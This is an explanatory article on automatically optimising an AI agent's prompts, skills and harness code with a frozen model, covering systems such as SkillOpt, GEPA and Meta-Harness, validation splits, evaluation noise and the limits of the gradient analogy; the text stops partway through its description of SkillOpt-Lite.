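# Optimising an agent's prompts and code without changing its weights: convergence, validation and overfitting

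## What is optimised, and how the loop works

An AI agent is a language model connected to code that lets it take actions such as opening files, running programs, searching, and trying again after an error. Developers can make an agent better at a kind of task by training the model further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They can also leave the weights alone and change the text and code around the model. People have long done this by hand, calling it prompt engineering, and since about 2022 researchers have been automating it. A second language model reads records of the agent's attempts and their scores, then proposes changes to the agent's instructions or code. A program keeps the changes that raise the score.

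A *frozen model* is one whose weights stay fixed throughout. The *harness* is the code around it. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include prompts, tools, memory, checking routines and control logic in the harness. A *skill* is a written procedure that the harness places in the model's context before a task starts. The *optimiser model* writes the edits, and it may be the same model the agent uses. It works from *traces*, which record the messages, tool calls, errors and result of each attempt.

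### One round, on a spreadsheet agent

In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) worked with an agent that edits spreadsheets. Its tasks came from SpreadsheetBench, a benchmark in which a program grades the saved workbook. The starting skill gave generic instructions to use Python's spreadsheet libraries and leave unrelated content alone. It did not warn that a formula written by a Python library has no stored value until a spreadsheet program recalculates the file. This omission matters because the grader reads stored values. An agent that is asked for an XLOOKUP, writes the formula and saves the file will therefore fail, and it will fail the same way on the next such task.

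In each round, the frozen model first attempts a batch of training tasks, 40 by default, with the current skill in its context. The harness logs each trace, and a scorer rates each attempt on a scale from 0 to 1.

The next step is diagnosis, in which the optimiser model receives the traces in groups of eight, with failures and successes kept separate, and instructions to look for mistakes that several attempts share. A fix based on a single trace tends to suit only that task, whereas a group can reveal a repeated mistake, such as leaving formulas where the grader needs numbers. The optimiser model then proposes edits that add, delete or replace passages of the skill. It merges duplicates, ranks the rest and applies only the top few, up to a cap called the edit budget, to produce a candidate skill.

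An edit based on a plausible diagnosis can still make the agent worse, so the frozen model attempts a separate set of validation tasks with the candidate skill. The candidate replaces the current skill only if its average score is strictly higher. Otherwise the program discards it, and the optimiser model receives the failed edits and the size of any drop in score when it writes later edits. The loop makes four passes through the training tasks, then runs the best skill on test tasks that were not used for training or validation.

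In the spreadsheet run, the accepted edits added rules requiring the agent to compute results in Python and write them as fixed values, even when the task mentions a formula. Other added rules required it to fill the whole target range and to reopen the saved file and look for gaps. The share of test tasks solved rose from 40.4% to 78.9%. GPT-5.5 was both the agent's model and the optimiser model, so the gain cannot be due to help from a stronger model.

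Most proposals fail at validation. Yang and colleagues examined final skills across six benchmarks, and each came from one to four accepted edits. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) reports a case in which SkillOpt and GEPA, a prompt optimiser from 2025, both accepted no edits and returned their starting text.

The same loop can edit code. *SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026) optimised a spreadsheet agent's harness as well as its skill. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini had a poor view of the data, and the edits widened the spreadsheet preview and added a final check of the output. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano kept getting stuck in repetitive reasoning after a tool call failed, so the new harness code detects the repetition and retries at low reasoning effort. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy was 66.2% with only the skill optimised and 77.6% with the harness optimised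 too.

### The objective

Let s stand for whatever text or code the optimiser model may edit. Shen and colleagues write the goal as maximising

f(s) = E[ R( H(M, z, s) ) ], with z drawn from D.

Here z is a task and D is the distribution of tasks that the agent should handle. H is the harness, which runs the frozen model M on the task with s in place, and R is the score. f(s) is the average score the agent would get over all tasks in D. When the harness itself is being edited, it becomes part of s. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) states the same objective for harness code and averages over traces as well as tasks, because the same model can act differently on each attempt at the same task.

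Nobody can compute f(s) exactly, because an evaluator can run only a limited number of tasks, each once or a few times. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates two levels of chance in the estimate, the choice of tasks and the outcome of each run. Each task i has its own success probability ρᵢ for a given agent, and f(s) is the average of ρᵢ over the whole population of tasks. The formula also requires a scorer, and R is expensive and uncertain when success is a matter of taste or takes an expert an hour to judge.

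f(s) also has no usable gradient. In ordinary training, each weight is a number, and calculus gives the direction in which a tiny change to it would improve the result. A skill is text, which can only change in discrete steps, such as swapping one word for another. It also affects the score through shell commands, file operations and a pass-or-fail grader, none of which has a useful derivative. Researchers with access to a model's internals can tune numerical vectors in place of a written prompt, but Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* that this takes more compute as models grow and that commercial interfaces may not provide gradients.

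*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with systems built from several model calls. The score covers only the end result, so it does not identify the prompt at fault, and developers usually have few tasks and a small budget for running them. Traces are therefore very important, because the trace behind a score of zero may contain the error message and the tool call that caused it.

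### Training, validation and test tasks

The loop needs three separate sets of tasks, because each set loses some of its value as evidence once it has influenced an edit.

The optimiser model uses training tasks to write edits. It may read everything about them, including the answers, so a high training score proves little because a skill could just list the solutions. Validation tasks are for accepting or rejecting edits. The optimiser model should not see their traces, and only the score should affect what happens next. Test tasks are for measuring the final result, and no decision about the skill may depend on them.

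Papers name and divide their data differently. Yang and colleagues call the validation set the selection split, and by default divide a benchmark 2:1:7 into training, selection and test tasks. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) splits its training data into one part for feedback and another for ranking candidates. Lee and colleagues use a single "search set" for both purposes and keep test results away from the optimiser model.

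According to Wang and colleagues, earlier studies of harness optimisation, including the one by Lee and colleagues, took feedback from the same benchmarks on which they reported final performance. Not every experiment in those studies did this; Lee's team held out test sets for text classification. Where it happened, the reported score combines gains from a better harness with gains from adapting to those particular tasks.

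### How far off one score can be

Suppose the agent truly succeeds on a fraction p of tasks, and an evaluator draws n tasks independently and runs each once. Every outcome is a 0 or a 1 with variance p(1 − p), so the average of n outcomes has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true one:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

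Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made the case for applying this kind of ordinary statistics to language-model evaluations, where it had often been missing. In percentage points the formula gives:

| Tasks (n) | Standard error at p = 0.5 | Standard error at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

A measured score falls within about two standard errors of the true success rate 95% of the time. For an agent with a true success rate of 50%, that range on 30 tasks is 32% to 68%.

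Validation sets in this field are often that small or smaller. Two of the SkillOpt benchmarks, LiveMathematicianBench and OfficeQA, left only 10 to 20 tasks for validation, so Shen and colleagues doubled the validation share to steady the scores. Noise of this size would hide a gain of three points, though not a gain of nearly 40 like the one on the spreadsheets.

Running each task several times helps, but only up to a point. With N attempts at each of n tasks, the variance of the average is

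[ Var(ρ) + E( ρ(1 − ρ) ) / N ] / n

The first term reflects how much tasks differ in difficulty, so adding tasks reduces it but repeating them does not. With 30 tasks and an overall success rate of 50%, if the agent has a 50% chance on every task, four attempts at each cut the standard error from 9.1 to 4.6 percentage points. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, the standard error stays at 9.1 points however many times the evaluator repeats them.

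Real agents vary a good deal between attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that single-run benchmark scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. They warn that published improvements of two or three points may be noise.

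Running the whole optimisation again produces a different skill, perhaps a worse one, and scoring a single skill more carefully cannot reveal this variation. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) measures it by repeating each optimisation at least eight times and scoring every resulting artifact repeatedly. After subtracting the scoring noise, the estimated spread between runs was zero in only 9 of 117 configurations. If repeated runs produced equally good artifacts, about half of the estimates should have been zero. The score of one optimised skill is therefore fairly weak evidence of how well the method would do next time.

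### From prompt search to whole harnesses

The first systems searched for a single instruction. Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), by Zhou and colleagues, gave a model a few example inputs and outputs, had it generate several candidate instructions for turning one into the other, and kept the candidate that scored best. On 24 small language tasks, the selected instructions matched or beat those written by people. Rewording the best instructions in further rounds added little, perhaps because the rewording did not take the model's errors into account.

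*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, in which a model criticises the current prompt based on a batch of mistakes, then edits the prompt to address the criticism. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented OPRO, which gives the model a list of earlier prompts with their scores, but no written criticism, and asks for a better prompt. With one of the prompts it produced, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 80.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 71.8% with the well-known "Let's think step by step".

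Meanwhile, the systems being optimised grew larger. In *DSPy*, Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) treated a chain of model calls as a program and built a compiler that fills in the prompts, mainly with worked examples from runs that scored well. MIPRO, by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, tuned instructions and examples together, using a statistical model to predict which combinations would do well. In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) passed written criticism backwards from one call to the next, much as training passes derivatives back through a network, though they note that "gradient" is a metaphor. GEPA (2025) based its edits on full traces and kept a pool of prompts that each do best on different tasks.

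In 2026 researchers moved on to optimising skills and entire harnesses. Lee and colleagues used a coding agent as the optimiser and let it search the code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate. They estimate that one evaluation gives the optimiser about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of material in OPRO, 8,000 in GEPA and up to 10 million in their own system. They think the approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

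### Why edit text and leave the weights alone

The companies behind many of the strongest models sell access to them but keep the weights, so a customer can change only the prompts and code around the model.

The next reason is that optimising text can take far fewer attempts than training weights. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that updates weights, on the small open model Qwen3 8B. GEPA scored 6% higher on average over six tasks and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. That comparison covers only one small model, and optimising text can still use many tokens. Yang and colleagues used between 21 million and 214 million tokens to optimise a single skill with GPT-5.5, depending on the benchmark. Each point gained on the test set took about 0.6 million tokens for spreadsheets and 46 million for questions about document images. The optimisation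 is done once, and afterwards the skill adds only its own length to the agent's context.

People can also read and correct the finished skills, which they can't do with a change to a billion weights. In the SkillOpt experiments the skills ran from 379 to 1,995 tokens, short enough for someone who knows the work to check in a few minutes and edit by hand. Reading a rule can show what it is for, though not whether it raises the score. For example, the spreadsheet skill's rule about fixed values suits a grader that reads cell values, but someone who asks for an XLOOKUP in a real workbook probably wants the formula.

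## The analogy with zeroth-order optimisation

Zeroth-order optimisation methods improve a quantity using only measurements of its value, without derivatives. For example, a designer can measure a wing's drag in a wind tunnel without having a formula for how a small change in shape would affect it. An agent's average score f(s) can also be measured but not differentiated, and researchers who optimise skills have borrowed heavily from the vocabulary of zeroth-order optimisation. SkillOpt-Lite, by Shen and colleagues, matches the field's standard tools one by one to techniques for editing skills.

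### Estimating a slope from scores

Let x be a list of d numbers and f(x) its score. The gradient of f lists the slope along each of the d axes, and a small move in the direction of the gradient raises the score fastest. To estimate it, a zeroth-order method evaluates f at a nearby point x + μu, where u is a direction, usually random, and μ is a small step. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, review the main estimators. Leaving out a scale factor that depends on how the method draws u, they are:

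| Estimator | Formula | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| One-point | f(x + μu) u / μ | 1 |
| Two-point (forward difference) | [f(x + μu) − f(x)] u / μ | 2 |
| Central difference | [f(x + μu) − f(x − μu)] u / 2μ | 2 |
| Coordinate | Σᵢ [f(x + μeᵢ) − f(x)] eᵢ / μ | d + 1 |

Here eᵢ is the direction that changes only the i-th number.

The function f(x, y) = −(x − 1)² − (y + 2)² is a hill with its top at (1, −2). At the origin the score is −5 and the gradient is (2, −4). Suppose a method has no access to this formula and estimates the slope in the direction (1, 1) with a step of 0.1. The score at (0.1, 0.1) is −5.22, so the forward difference gives a slope of (−5.22 + 5)/0.1 = −2.2. The score at (−0.1, −0.1) is −4.82, so the central difference gives (−5.22 + 4.82)/0.2 = −2.0. The true slope in that direction is 2 − 4 = −2. The forward difference is off by 0.2 because the hill curves, an error that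 cancels in the central difference.

A single slope gives a poor estimate of the gradient. Multiplying −2 by the direction gives (−2, −2), which would lower x even though the top of the hill lies at a higher x. A second measurement along (1, −1) gives a slope of 6 and the vector (6, −6). The average of the two vectors is (2, −4), the exact gradient. Two well-chosen directions are enough in a plane, but a problem with thousands of variables needs many more. According to Liu and colleagues, the squared error of the two-point estimate grows in proportion to d, and averaging over b random directions divides that part of the error by b.

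The one-point estimate is far noisier. In the example, it gives (−52.2, −52.2) for the direction (1, 1) and (48.2, 48.2) for the opposite direction. These average to (−2, −2), but neither is useful alone, so practitioners rarely use this estimator.

A larger step reduces the noise in the estimate but increases the error from curvature. If each score in the example carried a random error of 0.1, the central difference would have a standard error of 0.7 at a step of 0.1, and of 7 at a step of 0.01. Ma and Huang (2025), in *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization*, show how to remove the curvature error by randomising the step size, but they assume exact scores and point out that small steps amplify any noise.

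### The mapping in SkillOpt-Lite

Shen and colleagues replace x with a skill s and propose these counterparts:

| Classical tool | Formula | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | f(s + μu) | Score from running the agent |
| One-point estimate | f(s + μu) u | Reflection on a single trace |
| Averaging over a batch | (1/b) Σᵢ [f(s + μuᵢ) − f(s)] uᵢ | Lessons drawn from many traces |
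| Central difference | [f(s + μu) − f(s − μu)] / 2μ | Contrast between a success and a failure |
| Coordinate descent | [f(s + μeᵢ) − f(s)] eᵢ / μ | Edits confined to the faulty part |
| Trust region | Stay within distance Δ of s | Limit on the number or size of edits |
| Control variate | ĝ − c + E[c] | List of rejected edits |

They describe this as a structural analogy and concede that text has no "continuous, smooth manifold". This matters because every formula in the table relies on arithmetic that can't be done on text. An editor can add the sentence "write computed values, not formulas" to a skill, but cannot add a tenth of it. The number of changed words is also a poor substitute for μ, because changing "always" to "never" can reverse what an agent does, while rewording a whole page may have no effect. In ProTeGi, Pryzant and colleagues leave the size of each edit to the model.

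A one-point method picks a direction, tries it and weights it by the score. In reflection on a single trace, the agent first runs with the current skill, unperturbed, and the optimiser model then reads the trace and chooses an edit. If an attempt scores zero, the one-point formula multiplies the direction by zero and gives no update, whereas failed attempts are often the most useful ones for an optimiser model. With either method, the one attempt may be unrepresentative.

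Averaging a batch of numerical estimates reduces variance by a predictable amount: the mean of ten independent estimates has a tenth of the variance of one. Textual methods do not compute an average. In TextGrad, Yuksekgonul and colleagues concatenate the criticisms from a batch, and *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) does the same with traces. The optimiser model then has to find what the criticisms or traces have in common.

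If batching feedback worked like averaging, a larger batch would never make an individual step worse. The experimental results are mixed. In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), going from 5 to 20 examples per update raised the number of tasks that improved from 4 to 11 out of 13. In *K2P* (2026), which optimises prompts without labelled answers, average accuracy was 82.1% with one feedback case per revision, 86.8% with three and 83.7% with five. The number of revisions was the same throughout, so the drop from three to five was not due to fewer updates, but results varied enough between runs that it could be chance. *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (2025) found batches of 10 better than batches of 5 or 100 on algebra problems, and *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*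 (2026) found a slight decline beyond about 15 errors. When Yang and colleagues varied SkillOpt's reflection batch from 1 trace to 32, spreadsheet accuracy stayed between 75.4% and 77.9%.

*Reflective Context Learning* (2026) offers the sensible explanation that reading several traces together helps when the failures have a common cause and can hurt when they need separate fixes. Shen and colleagues argue that pooling "blurs" the signal, and they dropped it from SkillOpt-Lite. But they removed several other components at the same time, so their results do not show the effect of pooling alone.

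A central difference compares two opposite changes to x. In the supposed counterpart, *SkillCAT* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has the agent attempt the same task several times with the same skill but different random seeds. A model finds the point at which a successful attempt and a failed one diverge, then writes a lesson about it. Because the skill s is the same in both attempts, the numerator of the formula contains only noise, and the pair would give a numerical method no information.

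The lessons still seem useful. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SkillCAT solved 55.0% of the test spreadsheet tasks, compared with 32.5% without the contrast step. Accuracy was also 32.5% with only one attempt per task, which leaves no pair to contrast, so the extra attempts may account for part of the gain. Accuracy fell to 46.0% with seven attempts and 41.5% with nine. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to incidental failures that led to unnecessary rules.

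*SelfEvoSkill* (2026) comes closer to a real two-point difference because it compares runs with and without a skill, although the "step" is the entire skill document.

Coordinate descent changes one coordinate at a time while holding the others fixed. A skill has no fixed coordinates, because the places that need editing depend on the latest failure, rules interact, and the document changes length. In *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), a model flags suspicious actions in the traces, then narrows the search from skills to files to passages. One action may be traced to several passages.

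Finding the fault before editing looks like sound practical advice. *EmbodiSkill* (2026) reports 93.3% success on simulated household tasks when a model identified the relevant passage and the kind of revision needed, against 78.4% with coarser revisions. That comparison changed several features at once, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of finding the fault. The analogy with coordinate descent gives the advice little support, because coordinate descent can't identify the axis at fault from a single score.

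The weakest match in the analogy is between rejected edits and control variates. Suppose a new skill scores 60% on 30 tasks. The old skill scored 55% on the same tasks but averages 50% over thousands, so the 30 are probably easier than usual. A control variate corrects for this by subtracting 55% from the new skill's score and adding back the old skill's 50% average, which gives an estimate of 55%. This reduces noise without changing the estimate's expected value.

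SkillOpt keeps a list of rejected edits to change what the optimiser model proposes next. A closer analogy is tabu search, which keeps a list of recent moves to avoid repeating them. Removing the list lowered SkillOpt's scores by 1.6, 4.6 and 2.4 percentage points on three benchmarks. The list may well help, but differences this small could also be noise between runs.

The term "momentum" is borrowed just as loosely. In numerical optimisation, momentum adds a fraction of earlier steps to the current one. TextGrad's version optionally shows the optimiser model earlier drafts. *DLPO* (2025) gives a momentum formula with a suggested decay factor of 0.9, but the system never computes the formula. It shows the model the last three pieces of feedback and encourages it to give more weight to recent ones.

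### A number or an explanation

Shen and colleagues' own main reservation about the analogy is that an optimiser model has more information to work with. A classical method gets one number per query and has to infer everything else from how that number changes, while an optimiser model also reads the trace. On the spreadsheet tasks, a classical method would have to find the rule about fixed values by trial and error, but a model that knows how spreadsheets work can propose it after reading a few failed attempts.

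This also explains why a few accepted edits can be enough. There are so many possible skills that a search making random changes to the text would waste nearly all its evaluations. Reading the trace narrows the choice before any candidate is scored. By contrast, *Beyond the Capability Boundary* (2026) literally applies zeroth-order optimisation to agents, estimating gradients from loss values, and much of its design aims to make those evaluations more stable and reduce the compute they need.

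Shen and colleagues prefer to compare the process to debugging. The skill is a program written in ordinary language, the frozen model runs it, the trace is the execution log, and an edit is a patch. This describes the optimiser model's task better than zeroth-order optimisation does, but it assumes that the optimiser identifies the real cause of a failure. There is some evidence that a prompt can improve even when it doesn't.

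### Testing textual gradients

*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct tests of the claim behind ProTeGi and TextGrad that written feedback behaves like a gradient and can be passed backwards from one step to the next. In the standard procedure, one model call identifies how the answers should change, a second identifies how the prompt should change to produce better answers, and a third rewrites the prompt.

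The experiments used only Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks were expert-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), arithmetic with invented operators, and logic puzzles about who is lying, whose correct answer is occasionally "unknown". Each run made one pass through 30 training questions, three at a time. In 30 "naive" runs per condition, every new prompt automatically replaced the old one. In another five, the procedure generated three candidates per step and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt on 50 validation questions.

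Melcer and colleagues then broke parts of the procedure that should matter if the feedback were a gradient. In the wrong-answer condition, they shifted each multiple-choice answer by one, generated random answers to the puzzles, and added a random number between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic results. Each question kept the same wrong answer throughout.

| Change | What a gradient would predict | What happened |
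|---|---|---|
| One call replaces the three-call chain | Worse prompts | Significantly worse only on the puzzles, in naive runs |
| Feedback contains wrong answers | Much worse prompts | No significant loss on any dataset |
| Feedback contains no correct answers | Much worse prompts | Significant loss only on the puzzles, in naive runs |
| No training data; a model is just asked to improve the prompt | No reason to expect a gain | Significant gains on science and arithmetic, none on the puzzles |
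| Ten passes through the training questions | Training score keeps rising while test score levels off or falls | Training score about the same as after one pass |
| Ten passes with wrong answers | The prompt learns to reproduce them | It does not |

The wrong-answer result is the strongest evidence against the metaphor. Reversing the labels in ordinary training would push a model towards the wrong outputs. Here the optimiser model seems mostly to have written general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep answers within the length limit, and this advice does not depend on any one answer being right. The feedback still helped on the puzzles and the arithmetic, where prompts written from it did better than those written with no data.

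With 30 runs per condition, the test for harm from wrong answers had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations). With five runs the chance was only 12%, so the null results for validated runs are very weak evidence of no effect. Even with 30 runs, the experiment could have missed moderate harm from wrong answers. But a gradient computed from wrong labels should do severe harm, which 30 runs would probably have detected.

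**A wrong diagnosis raised the score.** Melcer and colleagues also traced one very successful prompt for the puzzles to a variant in which a second model, the critic, grades each answer without seeing the correct one. They tested the prompt's eight sections separately and found that the third mattered most. It instructed the agent never to accept "unknown" too early, because the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

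That is false. The rule began with a batch in which the agent had answered "unknown" to everything. For one puzzle, the critic labelled all three characters truthful, although one character's status could not be determined. The next model call generalised this mistake to all such puzzles, and the rewritten prompt turned it into a command. Accuracy rose because "unknown" is rarely correct and the agent had been using it too often. Feedback based on the real answers had to allow for genuine unknowns, so it produced advice that was more accurate but milder, and the agent scored lower because it often failed to follow it.

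In the other case study, Melcer and colleagues tested whether validation had helped with these puzzles by blocking harmful edits or simply by giving the procedure more chances to find a good prompt. They ran 40 new naive runs and 15 validated runs for each number of candidates per step from one to five. Validation with one candidate, which can block a bad edit but offers no extra choice, was not significantly better than no validation (p = 0.44), but validation with five candidates was (p = 0.0014). In this setting, most of the benefit seems to come from drawing more candidates and picking the best, which looks more like search than like following a gradient.

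All of this concerns one model answering self-contained questions without tools, so the optimiser model had no error messages or file contents to inspect. The comparison with debugging may fit agents that run code much better. SkillOpt's rule about stored spreadsheet values, for instance, addressed a real and repeatable cause of failure. The puzzle prompt shows that a higher score doesn't prove that the diagnosis behind an edit was correct.

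### Where the analogy is useful

The analogy holds up best for measurement. Choosing the size of a text edit involves a compromise similar to choosing a step size. An edit that affects one task in 20 can raise the average score by at most five percentage points, which is often too small a gain to detect with a validation set of 30 tasks. A large rewrite may have a more visible effect, but it mixes helpful and harmful changes that are hard to tell apart.

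Taking differences between two versions of the skill is also good practice, because running both on the same tasks removes much of the noise that comes from some tasks being harder than others. After each pass through the training tasks, SkillOpt runs the same 20 tasks with the previous and current skills and has the optimiser model write guidance from the changes. Yang and colleagues liken this step to momentum and call their broader analogy with deep learning "operational rather than decorative". Their results give some support to that claim for this step on at least one benchmark. On spreadsheets, SkillOpt scored 75.7% without the optimiser's running notes and 55.0% without both the notes and the comparison step. On the other two benchmarks tested, also removing the comparison raised scores slightly.

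"Momentum", "central difference", "coordinate descent" and "control variate" are only names for what these systems do, and the paired comparison would be just as reasonable without the name "momentum". The names can mislead a designer into expecting larger batches to help reliably or a list of rejected edits to cancel noise. The classical theorems about these tools assume functions of numbers, usually smooth ones, so using the names does not make the guarantees apply.

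## How candidate edits are written and searched

SkillOpt's optimiser model reads one batch of traces at a time, in groups of eight, and edits a single skill. Other systems keep a pool of versions, give a coding agent the whole record of earlier candidates, or search a list of on-off switches without using a language model to propose changes.

### GEPA: small batches and a pool of prompts

GEPA, by Agrawal and colleagues, optimises systems made of one or more model calls, each with its own prompt. Its pool of candidates at first holds only the starting prompts. Each round has five steps:

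1. Choose a parent from the pool and one of its prompts, taking the prompts in turn.
2. Run the parent on a small random batch of training tasks. Keep the traces, the scores and any text from the scorer, such as a compiler error.
3. Give this material and the current prompt to the optimiser model, which writes a new prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same small batch, and discard it if the score does not rise.
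5. Otherwise add it to the pool and run it on every validation task.

When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. Step 4 filters out many poor candidates before full validation, but validation still uses most of the budget. With the small model Qwen3 8B, the budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 attempts per benchmark, but GEPA needed only 79 to 737 attempts on training tasks to reach the best prompt.

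To choose a parent, GEPA finds the candidates with the highest score on each validation task. It removes any candidate that another one equals or beats on every task, then draws from the rest in proportion to the number of tasks on which each is best. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, B solves 3 and 4, and C solves 1 and 2. GEPA removes C because A solves both of those tasks and task 3 as well. A is among the best on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A method that always edited the prompt with the best average would ignore B, even though only B solves task 4.

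On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule improved on the starting prompts by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the top scorer and 5.1 for keeping the best four. In one run shown by Agrawal and colleagues, the top-scorer rule found a single improvement and used the rest of its budget without finding a better prompt. Under GEPA's rule, a prompt that solves a hard task once by luck can remain a parent for a long time, but this mostly just wastes edits because the final choice depends on the average score.

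GEPA can also merge two candidates, taking some prompts from each. Merging raised the average gain from 12.2 to 13.3 points with GPT-4.1 mini but lowered it from 9.6 to 7.2 points with Qwen3 8B.

### Meta-Harness: a coding agent with the full record

GEPA's optimiser model gets a few traces from one parent. In Meta-Harness, Lee and colleagues give the optimiser access to the source code, scores and traces of every harness tested so far, with one folder per harness. The optimiser is a coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files (here, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6). The folders hold far more text than fits in its context, so it searches them with ordinary command-line tools and opens only the files it selects.

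It then writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python file. A program checks that each new file has the required interface, runs it on the search tasks and saves the results in another folder. A new harness can start from any earlier version. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations.

In a ten-iteration run on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, the coding agent read a median of 82 files per iteration, split about equally between code and traces. The run started from a harness that scored 64.4%. The first two candidates each fixed suspected bugs and changed the prompt to encourage cleaning up files. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%. At the third iteration, the coding agent noted that both failed candidates included the prompt change. It restored the old prompt and kept the bug fixes, and the new candidate scored 63.3%.

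Three more attempts to change the prompt or control flow also scored below the starting harness. The seventh candidate, the best of the run, left those parts alone and added a snapshot of the machine, including its files and installed languages, to the first message. An optimiser that saw only the latest candidate could not have compared the first two failures. The diagnosis drawn from that comparison may still have been wrong, because a score near 64% from one run of 89 tasks has a standard error of about five points, nearly as large as those early drops.

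Better evidence for the value of traces comes from an experiment on text classification. Lee and colleagues kept the loop the same and changed what the coding agent could read:

| Material available | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Summaries did not make up for missing traces. With the same proposing model and number of evaluations, GEPA's best candidate reached 40.2%, below the 44.2% achieved by sampling independent rewrites of the starting harness. All these scores are on the search tasks, so they measure how well each method searched and give little evidence about performance on new tasks. The task also suits Meta-Harness, which Lee's team designed for rewriting programs, better than a prompt optimiser like GEPA.

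### HARBOR: searching a fixed list of switches

A harness often has optional features, and choosing which to turn on is a smaller problem than rewriting its code. Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *HARBOR*, studied nine on/off switches in a coding agent built at JP Morgan. The switches control features such as a cache of tool results, compression of old conversation and memory across sessions.

The team first tuned the switches by hand on TerminalBench-2, with GPT-5.4-nano as the agent's model. The agent solved 15 of 89 tasks with everything off and 17 with five features on. Adding a self-check before submission cut this to 13, because the model often revised correct answers into wrong ones. With a bundle of eight features, the agent solved 12. One of these features summarised long tool outputs before they reached the cache, so the agent later retrieved summaries that lacked the details it needed.

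HARBOR replaces this manual process with Bayesian optimisation, a method for problems where each test is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict a score for each untested configuration, with an uncertainty. It next tests a configuration with either a high predicted score or enough uncertainty to be worth exploring, taking cost into account. HARBOR starts by testing a varied set of configurations on eight tasks each and can move up to 22, 44 or all 89 tasks. It rejects a configuration if a pessimistic estimate of its score is too far below the score with every feature off. It also drops a switch if usage counters show that its feature never runs. The version that Sengupta and Wang tested uses a simpler regression instead of the full Bayesian model.

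HARBOR chose a configuration with two features on, which solved 17 tasks, the same as the best manual setting. Five of its proposals solved 17, 14, 15, 19 and 18 tasks, an average of 16.6, compared with 15 for the baseline with every feature off. A single score in this range has a standard error of more than three tasks, so the experiment does not show an improvement over the baseline. The features in the configuration that solved 19 tasks never ran, so it was equivalent to the baseline.

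Sengupta and Wang see much more room for improvement, because each of 81 tasks was solved by at least one configuration. But luck also raises that count. A task with a 15% chance of success has an 80% chance of being solved at least once in ten attempts, even if the switches have no effect. The clearest benefit was finding bugs. The usage counters showed that the agent saved lessons from failures but never retrieved them, and never called a component for predicting its next tool.

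### SkillOpt-Lite: a short loop around a coding agent

Shen and colleagues began with a pilot in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot read a single batch of traces from GPT-5.4-nano and edited the skill, with no validation. On mathematics and on questions about document images, the result beat SkillOpt after four full passes through the training tasks. On spreadsheets it was worse than the starting skill. SkillOpt-Lite therefore keeps the validation gate and drops most of the rest of SkillOpt, including its grouping and merging of reflections, its changing edit budget, its list of rejected edits and its comparison between passes. The full algorithm is:

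1. **Save the traces.** Run the frozen model on a batch of training tasks, 40 in the example command, with the current skill. Save each trace and its score as a separate text file.
2. **Explore.** A coding agent lists the files with shell commands, groups similar failures and chooses which traces to read closely, within a token limit.
3. **Find shared failures and patch.** The coding agent looks for causes that recur across tasks and writes a small patch to the skill.
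4. **Validate.** Run the patched skill on separate validation tasks. If its score is higher than the current skill's, it becomes the current skill, and if it is the highest so far, the program saves it as the best skill. Otherwise the patch goes into an archive.

The loop then takes the next batch. In the experiments, SkillOpt-Lite ran for ten batches, while SkillOpt ran for four passes or ten batches, whichever was longer. Each cell in the table below gives SkillOpt's test score, then SkillOpt-Lite's, in percent. SearchQA has questions with search-engine results, ALFWorld has simulated household tasks, and OfficeQA has questions about document collections.

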